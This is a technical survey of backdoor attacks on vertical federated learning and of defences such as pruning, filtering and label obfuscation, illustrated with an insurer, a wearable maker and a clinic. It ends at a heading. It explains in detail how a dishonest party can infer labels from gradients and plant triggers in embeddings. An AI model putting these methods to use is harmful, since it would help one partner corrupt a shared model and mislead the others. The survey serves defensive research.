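# Backdoor attacks on vertical federated learning, and the defences of filtering, trigger reverse-engineering and label obfuscation

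## How vertical federated learning works and where a backdoor can enter

Vertical federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several organisations hold separately, where each organisation has different information about the same people. For instance, a bank has records of its customers' loans, and a retailer has records of what many of those customers buy. Each organisation keeps its records private, runs them through its own neural network, and passes on only the output, a vector of numbers for each person called an embedding.

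In a backdoor attack on such a system, one participant tries to train a hidden rule into the shared model. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in that participant's contribution, the model gives the answer the participant wants. Otherwise the model works normally, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for a fault. Researchers have tried to stop these attacks by filtering out unusual embeddings, reconstructing the trigger, and disguising the labels from which the model learns. How well these defences can work depends largely on who holds which part of the system.

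*Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) traces federated learning to Google, which proposed it in 2016 to train models across millions of phones without collecting their data. Collaboration between companies came soon after. The Chinese bank WeBank, for example, worked with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. Such partners usually come from different industries, so they have more reason to cooperate than to compete.

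### An insurer, a wearable maker and a clinic

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the setting with an insurance company that wants to predict underwriting risk. The insurer has the labels, which are the risk classes of its existing customers, but lacks much of the information that would help to predict them. A maker of wearable devices has activity data on many of the same people, and a clinic has their health records.

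The insurer is the active party. It defines the task, holds the labels and produces the final prediction. The wearable maker and the clinic are passive parties, which supply only features (the input data). Before training, the three negotiate payment and model design, and the passive parties agree to take part in both training and later predictions.

The first technical step is to match records. The parties use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds the customers they have in common without exposing the customers they don't. From then on a given record number refers to the same person in all three databases. (The parties do learn which customers they share.)

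Training then proceeds in small batches. The insurer picks some record numbers and sends them out. Each party k looks up its own data x_k for those people and runs it through its bottom model f_k, the network it keeps on its own premises:

H_k = f_k(x_k)

Party k sends H_k, called the embedding, to the insurer. The insurer joins the embeddings end to end and feeds them into the top model, a network that only the insurer holds. The top model outputs a probability for each risk class, and a loss function L compares this output with the true label. The loss falls as the probability given to the true class rises.

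The learning happens on the way back. The insurer works out how the loss would change with each weight in the top model and adjusts the weights to lower it. It also computes ∂L/∂H_k, the gradient of the loss with respect to party k's embedding, and returns that vector to party k. For every number in the embedding, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change would raise the loss. Party k combines it with what it knows about its own network, using the chain rule:

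∂L/∂θ_k = Σ_i (∂L/∂H_i,k) · (∂H_i,k/∂θ_k)

θ_k stands for the weights of the bottom model, and i indexes the people in the batch. Party k computes the second factor itself, so it can update its weights without seeing a label or the top model. The cycle repeats until the loss stops falling.

In the basic version of this protocol, the parties exchange embeddings and gradients unencrypted. Liu, Kang and their co-authors also describe stricter versions, in which the parties use homomorphic encryption (which permits arithmetic on encrypted values) for these exchanges or protect the trained models too. A defence that inspects individual embeddings requires the basic version, or something close to it.

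Prediction uses only the forward half of the same cycle; there is no label to compare against and no gradient to send back. When someone applies for a policy, the insurer sends the applicant's record number to the wearable maker and the clinic, each returns an embedding, and the top model turns the joined embeddings into a risk class. The insurer may or may not tell the passive parties the prediction, but it needs an embedding from each of them because the top model was trained on all the embeddings together.

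### The attacker's goal

Suppose the wearable maker is dishonest and wants certain applicants to pass as low risk. "Low risk" is then its target class. Chen, Xiang and colleagues, in *Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning*, write the aim of such an attack as a sum of two training goals. In slightly simplified notation:

minimise over Θ: mean of L(F(x), y) over clean samples + mean of L(F(x with δ), τ) over poisoned samples

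F is the whole system, Θ is the set of all its weights, y is a sample's true label, δ is the trigger and τ is the target class. The first term represents the goal of classifying ordinary records correctly, which matters to the attacker because a model that performed badly would invite an investigation. The second term represents the goal of classifying any record that carries the trigger as τ, whatever its true label.

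The wearable maker cannot carry out this minimisation itself, since it controls the weights of only one bottom model and none of the labels. Instead, it can repeatedly include the trigger in its contributions for records that the insurer has labelled "low risk". During the insurer's ordinary training, the top model can then learn to use the trigger as a shortcut for predicting that label. To do this, the attacker has to know or guess which records belong to the target class, a problem known as label inference.

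During training, the attacker can change the raw data that goes into its bottom model, change the embedding that comes out, or tamper with the returned gradient before using it. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the embedding gives the attacker more freedom, because an altered image must still consist of valid pixel values, whereas an embedding is just a list of numbers. At prediction time, the attacker adds the trigger to the embedding of an applicant it wants to favour, and the insurer approves someone it would otherwise have turned down.

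An attacker may not need to interfere with training. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that follows the protocol honestly throughout training and records its embeddings. At prediction time, it replaces an applicant's embedding with one built to resemble those of the target class. The paper classes this as a backdoor attack, although that stretches the term a little, since the attacker has planted nothing in the model. A defence that only cleans up the training process would not stop it.

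### Who sees what

The protocol divides knowledge very unevenly between the two roles.

| | Passive party (the possible attacker) | Active party (the defender) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Its own | Its own, if it has any |
| Training labels | None | All |
| Embeddings | Its own | All parties' |
| Gradients | Those returned for its own embeddings | All those that pass through the top model |
| Networks | Its own bottom model | The top model, and its own bottom model if it has one |
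| Predictions | Only if the active party shares them | All |

In *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), one of the first backdoor attacks designed for vertical federated learning, the attacker can choose which samples to poison and in which training rounds to act. It cannot change which records are in a batch or the length of the embedding, which the active party sets. Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) note in *FILTER* that some older defences look for samples whose loss behaves oddly early in training, so an attacker can evade them by waiting.

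Researchers disagree about how much else the attacker knows. Bai and colleagues assume it has one labelled example of the target class. Liu, Lou and their co-authors assume it has a small labelled set, because partners cooperate on a shared objective and typically exchange a few training examples beforehand. Zhao and colleagues consider all of this unrealistic. The insurer has no obligation to tell the wearable maker what it is predicting, and a passive party may not know how many classes there are, let alone what they mean. Both views probably fit some real contracts. A partner that has negotiated a price for its data will often have some idea what the data is for, but that is much less information than a set of labelled examples would provide.

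Researchers also disagree about what to assume about the defender. The insurer sees every embedding but cannot check that it really came from a customer's activity data. Many defences therefore start from clean reference data, meaning samples the defender knows are not poisoned. Chen and colleagues require a clean validation set of 5% and call this reasonable because anyone who trains a model needs some data to validate it. Zhao and colleagues reject the assumption that the defender has clean data. Their objection is especially strong in the vertical setting, because the insurer can vouch for a validation record's label, but the record's embedding still comes from the passive parties. The sample is therefore clean only if the attacker has not altered it.

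### The contrast with horizontal federated learning

Most earlier research on federated backdoors concerned horizontal federated learning, where the parties hold the same kinds of features about different people, such as two hospitals with similar record systems but different patients. Each party trains a full copy of the model on its own data and sends its update to a server, which averages the updates and sends the new model back. Each party can then make predictions by itself.

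The horizontal setting is easier for an attacker in some ways. The attacker has labels for its own data and can falsify them, and it receives the complete model. However, according to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), the server may average its update with hundreds or thousands of honest ones. A vertical federation has only a handful of members. If two passive parties supply embeddings of equal length, each controls half of the top model's input. A vertical attacker also controls part of the input at prediction time and can insert its trigger there, while a horizontal attacker has to find some other way to get its trigger into the finished model's input.

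Defending a vertical system also differs from defending a horizontal one. In *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for horizontal systems, the server receives every client's model update in every round. Each update describes a change to the same network trained on the same features, so the server can compare the updates and look for outliers. (Some horizontal systems use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates and prevents this comparison.) Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *VFLIP* why this method does not work in vertical systems. An embedding of step counts and an embedding of blood tests come from different data through different networks, so a large distance between them does not indicate an attack.

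However, all the embeddings for one record number describe the same person, so the insurer can check whether the wearable maker's embedding is the kind that usually appears with the clinic's. No passive party can run that check, because each sees only its own contribution.

### Why the defender cannot just repair the model or expel the suspect

When a single company owns a whole model and suspects a backdoor, two standard remedies are to prune the network, which means deleting the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, or to retrain it on data the company trusts. The insurer can do either to its top model, but not to the bottom models, which are on other companies' computers. One of those models belongs to the attacker. Retraining the whole system would mean running the same protocol with the same participants, so the attacker could plant the backdoor again.

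Cho and colleagues found that pruning did little to stop a backdoor attack when the attacker knew the training labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and divided the features of each image among four parties, one of them the attacker. Without a defence, the VILLAIN attack caused 99.84% of triggered images to be classified as the target class. Ordinary pruning reduced this only to 99.76%, and a more elaborate method, adversarial neural pruning, to 99.80%. The researchers tried a wide range of pruning strengths and reported the best result that kept the model accurate, so a poor choice of settings does not explain the failure. Adversarial neural pruning was somewhat more effective when the attacker had to infer the labels, cutting VILLAIN's success rate from 86.96% to 64.83%.

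Expelling a suspected party can damage the model, because the top model depends on that party's embeddings, including the honest ones. Sun, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and IP-Protecting Vertical Federated Learning against Unexpected Quitting of Parties*, measured the effect of a departure by splitting each CIFAR-10 image between an active and a passive party. Together the two reached 74.53% accuracy. When the passive party left and the active party filled the gap with zeros, accuracy fell to 51.24%. A model that the active party had trained alone reached 62.84%, so the active party ended up worse off than if it had never collaborated. This is a severe test, and losing one of sixteen partners would presumably reduce accuracy less. But Zhao and colleagues also conclude that excluding a party typically means rebuilding the system from scratch.

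An expelled party also keeps what it has already learned. Sun and colleagues found that such a party could use its trained bottom model and 400 labelled examples to build a classifier with 58.02% accuracy, compared with 59.73% when it trained from scratch with every label.

Some designs do tolerate a missing party. Sun and colleagues propose leaving out passive parties' embeddings at random during training, so that the top model does not rely too heavily on any one of them. This raised accuracy after a departure by more than 8% on CIFAR-10, but the gap between the model that had lost a party and the one trained alone was 11.6 percentage points. *Vertical Federated Learning with Missing Features During Training and Inference* (Valdeira, Wang and Chi, 2024) describes a system that averages the embeddings instead of joining them end to end, so the top model can accept any number of them. The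 system also trains on randomly chosen subsets of the parties. On CIFAR-100, a harder image collection, it beat standard training even when no features were missing. An insurer that had built its system this way could drop a suspected party with much less loss of accuracy, but it would have to choose the design before training and would still need to work out which party to drop.

In the standard design, the insurer usually has to keep working with a suspected party, but it can filter or alter what it receives, modify its own top model, or change the information it sends out.

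### Measuring an attack and a defence

Nearly all of the experiments measure clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of samples without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered samples that the model assigns to the target class. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to keep clean accuracy high and lower the attack success rate.

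A third measure, utility recovery, is much rarer and measures how well the defended model predicts the true class of triggered samples. A made-up case shows why it is needed. Suppose the insurer sorts applicants into five risk grades, A to E, and the wearable maker's target is A. The insurer tests its system on 1,000 ordinary applicants, then on 1,000 applicants who carry the trigger and whose true grades range from B to E.

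| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicants graded correctly | 850 | 820 |
| Triggered applicants graded A | 950 | 100 |
| Triggered applicants graded correctly | 40 | 300 |
| Triggered applicants given some other wrong grade | 10 | 600 |

The defence has cut the attack success rate from 95% to 10% and lowered clean accuracy only from 85% to 82%, which are good results on the two usual measures. But utility recovery is just 30%. Seven in ten triggered applicants still get the wrong grade, and the attack success rate excludes most of these errors. The wearable maker can now rarely get an applicant an A, but it can still cause a wrong grade for most of the applicants it targets, so the defence would do little to stop it if its aim were sabotage.

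Something very similar happens with real defences. Zhao and colleagues tested VFLMonitor, which checks embeddings at prediction time, on a vehicle-classification dataset with two parties and three classes. They averaged the results over nine attacks, using versions of the measures that give each class equal weight. VFLMonitor reduced the attack success rate from 73.68% to 29.03%. Utility recovery with the defence was 31.79%, which is about what guessing among three classes would give and slightly lower than the 35.66% without it.

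## How an attacker without labels finds samples of the target class

The wearable maker needs the top model to associate its trigger with "low risk". The insurer holds the labels, so the wearable maker can't use a dirty-label attack, in which it would add the trigger to any record and relabel that record "low risk". If it adds the trigger to a high-risk customer's record, the insurer still trains the model to predict "high risk", and the model associates the trigger with the wrong class. Bai and colleagues conclude that a backdoor attack on a vertical system must be a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to samples that already belong to the target class.

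This is why *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) calls label inference a prerequisite for any backdoor that targets a particular class. But the attacker doesn't have to find every sample in that class. Bai and colleagues' attacker poisons 1% of the training data by default, which on CIFAR-10 is 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class. Including wrong samples does more harm than missing right ones. *HASSLE* (2025), which describes another attack on vertical systems, explains that a sample from the wrong class can weaken the model's attention to the trigger.

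### Reading the label from a gradient

In the simplest vertical systems, the active party has no top network. Each party's bottom model outputs one score per class, known as a logit, and the active party adds up the parties' scores. It turns the totals h_1, h_2 and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

S_j = exp(h_j) / Σ_v exp(h_v)

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class y:

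L = −log S_y = −h_y + log Σ_v exp(h_v)

Differentiating with respect to each total gives two cases:

∂L/∂h_j = S_j, if j is a wrong class

∂L/∂h_j = S_j − 1, if j is the true class

Softmax probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the gradient is positive for every wrong class and negative for the true one. Each total is the sum of the parties' scores, so the wearable maker gets back this same gradient for its own scores.

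Suppose the totals for one customer are 2.0 for low risk, 1.0 for medium and 0.1 for high. The softmax probabilities are then 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, and the gradient depends on the customer's true class as follows.

| True class | Gradient on "low" | Gradient on "medium" | Gradient on "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.341 | 0.242 | 0.099 |
| Medium | 0.659 | −0.758 | 0.099 |
| High | 0.659 | 0.242 | −0.901 |

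The insurer returns one of these rows, and the wearable maker only has to look for the minus sign to find the position of the true class. Fu, Zhang and colleagues tried this on six datasets in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) and recovered every training label. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* describes the method as generally restricted to two-class tasks, but this is hard to reconcile with its success on a dataset with 100 classes. Its stronger objection is that the attacker needs unusually direct access to the gradients. The wearable maker would also still have to work out which position stands for "low risk".

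A top network, like the insurer's in the previous section, prevents this direct reading. The wearable maker then receives a gradient on its embedding. Each number in that gradient mixes the class gradients in proportions that depend on weights the maker cannot see. The maker can still compare the directions of two gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. According to *HASSLE*, in a two-class task the similarity is positive for samples with the same label and negative otherwise, as long as the weights barely change between the two readings.

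The rule fails with three classes. The "medium" and "high" rows in the table have a cosine similarity of about 0.14, even though their labels differ, because both gradients push the "low" score down. In *HASSLE*, the attacker therefore starts with one sample it knows is in the target class. *HASSLE* describes this as the minimum information needed for label inference with more than two classes.

### Recovering labels from batch averages

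Encryption might seem to solve the problem. Under the stricter protocols that use homomorphic encryption, a passive party never sees the gradient for an individual sample, only the gradient on its own weights, averaged over the batch. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can often undo the averaging. They studied the design without a top network, where each bottom model ends in a layer that turns M numbers per person into C class scores. For a batch of B people, the gradient on that layer's weights is a matrix product:

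Q = U A

Q is the averaged gradient, which the attacker receives. A has one row per person, containing the M inputs to the last layer, and the attacker can compute it from its own data. U, which is unknown, has one column per person, containing that person's gradient with respect to the class scores, so the negative entries in U reveal the labels.

Each class gives M equations in B unknowns. If the batch is no larger than M and no row of A is a combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution and the attacker recovers every label. Suppose a batch has two people, whose rows in A are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the "low risk" row of Q is (0.3, −0.4) after the attacker multiplies the average by two. If u_1 and u_2 are the two people's gradients on "low risk", then u_1 + u_2 = 0.3 and u_2 = −0.4, so u_1 = 0.7. Only u_2 is negative, so only the second person is low risk.

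With a larger batch the equations have many solutions, but most can be ruled out because each person's column must contain exactly one negative number and sum to zero. The attacker also needs only the signs. Liu, Zou and their co-authors search for a solution by gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random guesses for everyone's labels and the active party's scores, and computes the averaged gradient those guesses would produce. It then repeatedly adjusts the guesses to reduce the squared difference between that gradient and the one it received.

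Without any labelled examples, gradient inversion recovered 97.7% of labels on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, 93.4% with 512 and 89.3% with 2,048. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 99.9%, 96.9% and 92.2% with the same batch sizes. But gradient inversion, like reading signs directly, depends on the active party only adding up scores. In the insurer's system, the equations would also contain the unknown weights of the top model.

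### Building a classifier from a few known labels

Other methods do work when there is a top network. Fu and colleagues observed that training makes the attacker's bottom model informative about the labels, because the returned gradients push it towards embeddings that separate the classes. In their attack, called model completion, the attacker adds a small, untrained classification layer to its bottom model after training ends. It then fine-tunes the result on a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones.

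In one experiment, the attacker had half of each CIFAR-10 image and 40 labels, four per class, for a training set of 50,000. The model the attacker completed with these labels classified 80.2% of the training images correctly. With only 10 labels, accuracy was 65.5%, but it fell to 11.6% when the same procedure started from an untrained bottom model, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Most of the attacker's knowledge therefore came from the federation's own training.

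In an active version, the attacker enlarges the updates to its own bottom model so its embeddings improve faster and the top model relies on them more. This raised accuracy on the training images from 80.2% to 84.8%. It lowered the shared model's accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%, a drop the active party could easily overlook.

An attacker that wants to poison the training process needs labels before training ends. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) uses a similar idea partway through training. (Xuan and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack that year.) Naseri's attacker collects labelled examples from outside the training set, runs them through its partly trained bottom model, and trains a surrogate classifier on the resulting embeddings. The attacker then uses the surrogate in place of the top model to label its training samples.

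The attacker then has to decide when to stop inferring labels and start poisoning. Naseri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled examples and 100 rounds of training. Switching after 60 rounds gave an attack success rate of 85%. Switching after 10 rounds gave 35%, because the inferred labels were still poor, and switching after 90 gave 37%, because too little training remained to plant the backdoor. Naseri and colleagues switched when the shared model reached about 70% of its final accuracy. A real passive party can't see that accuracy, so it would have to guess when to switch.

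They conclude that the attacker needs to label about 60% of samples correctly. Another of their experiments suggests that lower overall accuracy can be enough. When the attacker had labelled examples for only four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its label accuracy fell to 34%, yet the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. The four classes included the target class and the class that the attacker wanted the model to mistake for it, so the attacker didn't need the other six.

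### Testing samples by swapping embeddings

VILLAIN, Bai and colleagues' attack, starts from a single known sample of the target class. Suppose the wearable maker knows one low-risk customer and wants to test another. When the second customer's record comes up in training, it sends the honest embedding and notes the length of the gradient g that comes back. The next time the record comes up, it sends the known low-risk customer's embedding instead and receives a new gradient ĝ. It classes the second customer as low risk if both of these conditions hold, where θ and μ are thresholds it has chosen:

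‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖ ≤ θ and ‖g‖ ≤ μ

If the second customer is also low risk, the substitute matches the insurer's label and the loss stays small, so the gradient stays small too. If the customer is high risk, the substitute conflicts with the label and the gradient grows. The second condition excludes samples that the model was already predicting badly. The test is unreliable until the model has learned something, so the attacker skips the first few epochs (passes through the training data).

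Each swap feeds the top model a false embedding, and many swaps could harm the model or attract attention. The attacker therefore trains a small classifier to pick the most promising candidates, 14 from each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10. The attacker also varies the substitute by drawing on samples already identified, because the same vector under many record numbers would look odd. With these precautions, label inference alone lowered the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 79.3% to 78.1%. On CINIC-10, a larger image collection, it fell from 63.1% to 59.4%.

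In two-party tests on six datasets, 90% to 96% of the samples VILLAIN selected belonged to the target class. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 68.1% for Fu and colleagues' passive method and 76.4% for their active one. VILLAIN's accuracy there fell to 72.3% with eight parties and 65.4% with sixteen. With more parties, the attacker holds a smaller part of each image, and the top model depends less on what the attacker sends. Fu and colleagues' active method also did worse in larger federations. On breast-tissue images, its F1 score (which accounts for both missed samples and false alarms) stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties but dropped to about 0.60 with ten.

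### Using less of the active party's information

All of these methods use what the active party returns during training, so the active party can interfere with them, for instance by adding noise to the gradients. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this by inferring the labels before training begins. The attack requires several dishonest parties that pass raw features to one another. Each then trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sample into a short summary and learns to rebuild the sample from that summary.

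To make the summaries separate the classes, the attackers add a second training goal, the triplet loss:

max(d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + κ, 0)

Here d is the distance between two summaries, a and p are samples of the target class, and n is a sample of another class. The loss is zero when n is farther from a than p is by at least a margin that depends on κ. Each attacker then trains a classifier on the summaries and keeps the samples that the classifier confidently assigns to the target class. The attackers poison only the samples that a majority of them kept.

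Lee and colleagues still assume that the attackers have labels for a small share of the samples, typically under 1%. Their scenario also involves many small devices, such as hijacked drones, and several companies in a small federation seem less likely to pool customer data in secret. The method also depends on how well the raw features predict the label. Pictures of cars and trucks differ visibly, but step counts may not cluster neatly by insurance risk.

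*LEA* (2026) aims to work without any known labels. The attacker sorts its samples into clusters and tries every way of assigning class labels to the clusters. For each assignment, it trains a simulated model and compares the first-round gradients with those from the real system, then chooses the assignment with the closest match. Three classes allow 6 assignments, but ten allow 3,628,800, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The attacker also has to know how many classes there are.

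*Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents LFBA, an attack that it says needs no information about the task's labels. LFBA uses the returned gradients, which reflect what the labels mean, to choose which samples to poison. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list LFBA among the attacks that require target-class labels. The two descriptions may be compatible, because gradients can show that a group of customers probably share a label, but an attacker that wants "low risk" customers still needs some way to tell which group has that label.

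### What a passive party can plausibly know

The methods differ widely in what the attacker must have before it starts.

| Method | Prior knowledge of labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient signs (Fu and colleagues) | None | A gradient for each sample; no top network |
| Gradient inversion (Liu, Zou and colleagues) | None | Batch-averaged gradients; no top network |
| Model completion (Fu and colleagues) | A few samples of every class | A trained bottom model |
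| Surrogate classifier (Naseri and colleagues) | Labelled outside examples, including the target class | A partly trained bottom model |
| Embedding swapping (Bai and colleagues) | One target-class sample | A gradient for each sample |
| Variational autoencoder (Lee and colleagues) | Typically under 1% of samples | Colluding parties that share features |
| Label enumeration (*LEA*) | The number of classes | First-round gradients |
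| LFBA (Shen and colleagues) | Disputed | Gradients on the attacker's embeddings |

Zhao and colleagues object that a passive party may not know what the model predicts, in which case it could not have even one labelled sample. They conclude that no existing backdoor attack is feasible if the attacker has to start with no knowledge of the task.

Some attack researchers had already argued that labels are easy to get from outside. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy them from its own employees, and Naseri and colleagues point out that an attacker can collect extra images with the same labels. Both methods depend on the attacker already knowing the task, and they work better for some labels than for others. An employee knows whether they have defaulted on a loan, but may not know which risk grade an insurer has given them. Similarly, a person can recognise a cat in a picture but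 can't work out a stranger's underwriting class from their step counts.

Attack designers also disagree about how easily an attacker can get labelled samples. Liu, Zou and their co-authors write that balanced sets of labelled samples can be difficult or impossible to obtain in practice. Their own replacement attack can skip label inference but still needs at least one known target-class sample, and they used ten in their experiments. *A practical clean label backdoor attack with limited information* (2023) also criticises earlier attacks for needing a lot of information that is not readily available, as do Shen and colleagues.

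Zhao and colleagues also outline an attack for an attacker that knows nothing about the task, which they have not built but offer as a direction for research. The attacker would cluster the training samples and give each cluster its own trigger. After deployment, it would send embeddings containing each trigger and watch the response to learn what the trigger does. This would require some view of the outcome, such as which applicants the insurer accepted.

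### When the signals appear, and how accurate the labels must be

Even an attacker with the right starting knowledge has limited time to use it. Zhao and colleagues tracked how well gradients and embeddings clustered by class during training. The gradients were informative only early in training, while the embeddings were useless until the bottom model began to extract meaningful features. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks* likewise reports that the differences between classes' gradients fade as training stabilises.

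The softmax formula helps to explain why the gradients fade. At the start of training, a three-class model gives each class a probability of about 0.33, so the gradient is about −0.67 for the true class and 0.33 for each of the others. Once the model gives the true class a probability of 0.98, the gradients are −0.02 and roughly 0.01, so the difference between them is much smaller. How quickly the gradients shrink depends partly on the difficulty of the task, which the attacker doesn't control. An attacker that relies on embeddings has to wait for them to improve, but *HASSLE* advises inserting triggers as early as possible so that the top model has time to learn them.

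Zhao and colleagues also measured how label errors affect LFBA by running it with labels of controlled quality, from perfect downwards. On Vehicle, a three-class dataset, lowering label quality by 20% could cut the attack success rate by more than 25%. By that standard, the 65% accuracy that VILLAIN reached on CIFAR-10 with sixteen parties would seriously weaken an attack.

However, LFBA failed completely on Satellite, a set of satellite images divided among sixteen parties, even with the true labels. Its own label inference worked well on Vehicle but poorly on Satellite and on PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings. LFBA still reached a 78.37% success rate on PTB-XL in the main comparison of attacks, so poor label inference does not always stop an attack.

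## How the backdoor is planted through embeddings and gradients

Once the wearable maker has a list of customers who are probably low risk, it needs to link its trigger to the low-risk class. Most attacks train the top model to react to the trigger. An older approach trains the attacker's own bottom model to disguise triggered records, and a recent one acts only at prediction time. The difference matters because the insurer can't repair the wearable maker's network.

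### Training on another sample's gradient

Liu, Zou and colleagues designed their replacement attack for systems without a top network. The attacker adds a trigger to the raw data of some training samples, which can belong to any class.

Suppose customer A is high risk and customer B is a known low-risk customer. The wearable maker adds the trigger to A's data. When A's record comes up in training, it sends B's embedding under A's record number. When the gradients come back, it ignores the one for A and uses the one for B to train its bottom model on A's data:

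update for A = γ · (∂L/∂H_B) · (∂H_A/∂θ)

B's gradient raises the "low risk" score, so the bottom model learns to give a high "low risk" score to any data containing the trigger. The factor γ strengthens this effect. The insurer's database still lists A as high risk, but the bottom model has trained as if A were low risk.

An attacker that has already inferred A's label can get the same result by subtracting 1 from the target class's entry in the gradient and adding 1 to the true class's entry. In the earlier three-class example, the gradient for a high-risk customer was (0.659, 0.242, −0.901). The change turns it into (−0.341, 0.242, 0.099), which is exactly what the insurer would have returned for a low-risk customer.

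Encryption doesn't prevent either version. Under homomorphic encryption, the attacker can still copy an encrypted gradient from one record to another without reading it, and can add 1 to or subtract 1 from an encrypted number. Encryption also makes the attack somewhat harder to detect, because the insurer can't inspect individual embeddings.

In the original experiments, the attack success rate exceeded 90% at some settings of γ, but very large values ruined the model's ordinary accuracy. The tests were small, and the one on CIFAR images used only 20 triggered samples, so each sample moved the success rate by five percentage points. In *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of gradient replacement. It succeeded 98.93% of the time on breast-tissue images, but only 44.07% on CIFAR-10 and 19.21%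 on ImageNet, a large photo collection. Success depended heavily on which target-class sample the attacker knew.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 80.96% to 77.08%. Xuan and colleagues blame the random vectors that the attacker sends in place of poisoned samples' embeddings. Liu, Zou and colleagues include this substitution as an option, to stop the active party from learning to link a triggered embedding to its true label.

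Without encryption, the insurer could notice B's embedding under A's record number, or a random vector unrelated to what the clinic sends for A. It can't see the gradient swap, which happens on the wearable maker's own computers.

### Sending a chosen vector in place of the embedding

*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* concerns a two-party system in which one company has the labels but too few features, and the other supplies more. Its attack, BASL, uses an entire embedding as the trigger. According to Liu, Lou and colleagues, who ran BASL as a baseline, the attacker uses a clustering algorithm to find the densest point in a group of similar embeddings, then scales that vector up to give it more influence on the top model.

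During training, the wearable maker would send this vector for some customers it believes to be low risk, and the top model would learn to associate the vector with low risk. The maker could later send the same vector for any applicant it wanted to favour. The vector contains no information about that applicant, so it may well conflict with what the clinic sends. The insurer might also notice nearly identical embeddings under many record numbers.

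Other attackers compute their trigger by optimisation. Liu, Lou and their co-authors describe two such attacks. TECB trains a trigger on a few labelled samples, then uses gradient replacement to reduce the mismatch between training and prediction. LR-BA generates its trigger with a surrogate model that stands in for the parts the attacker can't see.

### Adding a pattern to a genuine embedding

VILLAIN keeps the honest embedding and adds a fixed pattern to it, so poisoned embeddings still differ from one customer to the next. Bai and colleagues define the trigger as:

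E = M ⊗ (β · Δ)

Δ repeats the pattern +δ, +δ, −δ, −δ. M is a mask of ones and zeros that confines the pattern to certain positions in the embedding, ⊗ means multiplication position by position, and β sets the strength. The size δ is the average standard deviation, across samples, of the embedding values at the chosen positions. VILLAIN uses the positions that vary most, because a change there is harder to notice.

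A linear top model shows why this works. Suppose the wearable maker's embedding has just two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the insurer distinguishes only low risk from high risk. The top model computes a score

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + c

where c is the contribution of the other parties, and turns it into a probability of low risk, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Adding the trigger raises the score by w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, whatever the honest embedding was. The attacker needs training to make that sum large.

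Suppose the two numbers are always equal for honest customers, the weights start at (1, 1), and the trigger is (0.5, −0.5). At first the trigger has no effect, because 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Then the insurer trains on a low-risk customer whose embedding contains the trigger. With learning rate r, gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

change in w = r (1 − p)(h + E)

Every poisoned customer therefore adds a little of E to the weights. High-risk customers never carry the trigger during training, so their updates don't remove it. If the remaining updates cancel out, the weights might eventually reach (3, −1). The table shows an example of a high-risk applicant for whom the other parties contribute c = −1.4.

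| Embedding sent | Chance of "low risk", weights (1, 1) | Chance of "low risk", weights (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: (0.2, 0.2) | 27% | 27% |
| With trigger: (0.7, −0.3) | 27% | 73% |

The trigger now changes the decision, while honest applicants get the same score as before, so the attack is visible in the embedding but not in clean accuracy. If honest values range from −1 to 1, 0.7 and −0.3 are both ordinary, but no honest customer has two numbers that far apart. A defence that checked each number separately would miss this, whereas one that had learned how the numbers normally go together could catch it. Real embeddings are less tidy (Bai and colleagues' had 64 numbers), and real top models are seldom linear, but the same kind of evidence can exist.

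With two parties and 1% of the training data poisoned, VILLAIN succeeded on average more than 90% of the time across six datasets. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 98.68%, and clean accuracy was 76.87%, down from 78.29% without an attack. A fixed pattern that overwrote part of the embedding succeeded only 23.66% of the time, even though the attacker found its samples by the same embedding-swapping method. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of VILLAIN's additive trigger, because VILLAIN also varied its trigger at random during training and the fixed pattern didn't change.

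The attack weakens as the attacker's share of the input shrinks. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was still 98.57% with four parties, but it fell to 65.59% with eight and 23.57% with sixteen. Part of this decline comes from poorer label inference, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the trigger.

### VILLAIN against older defences

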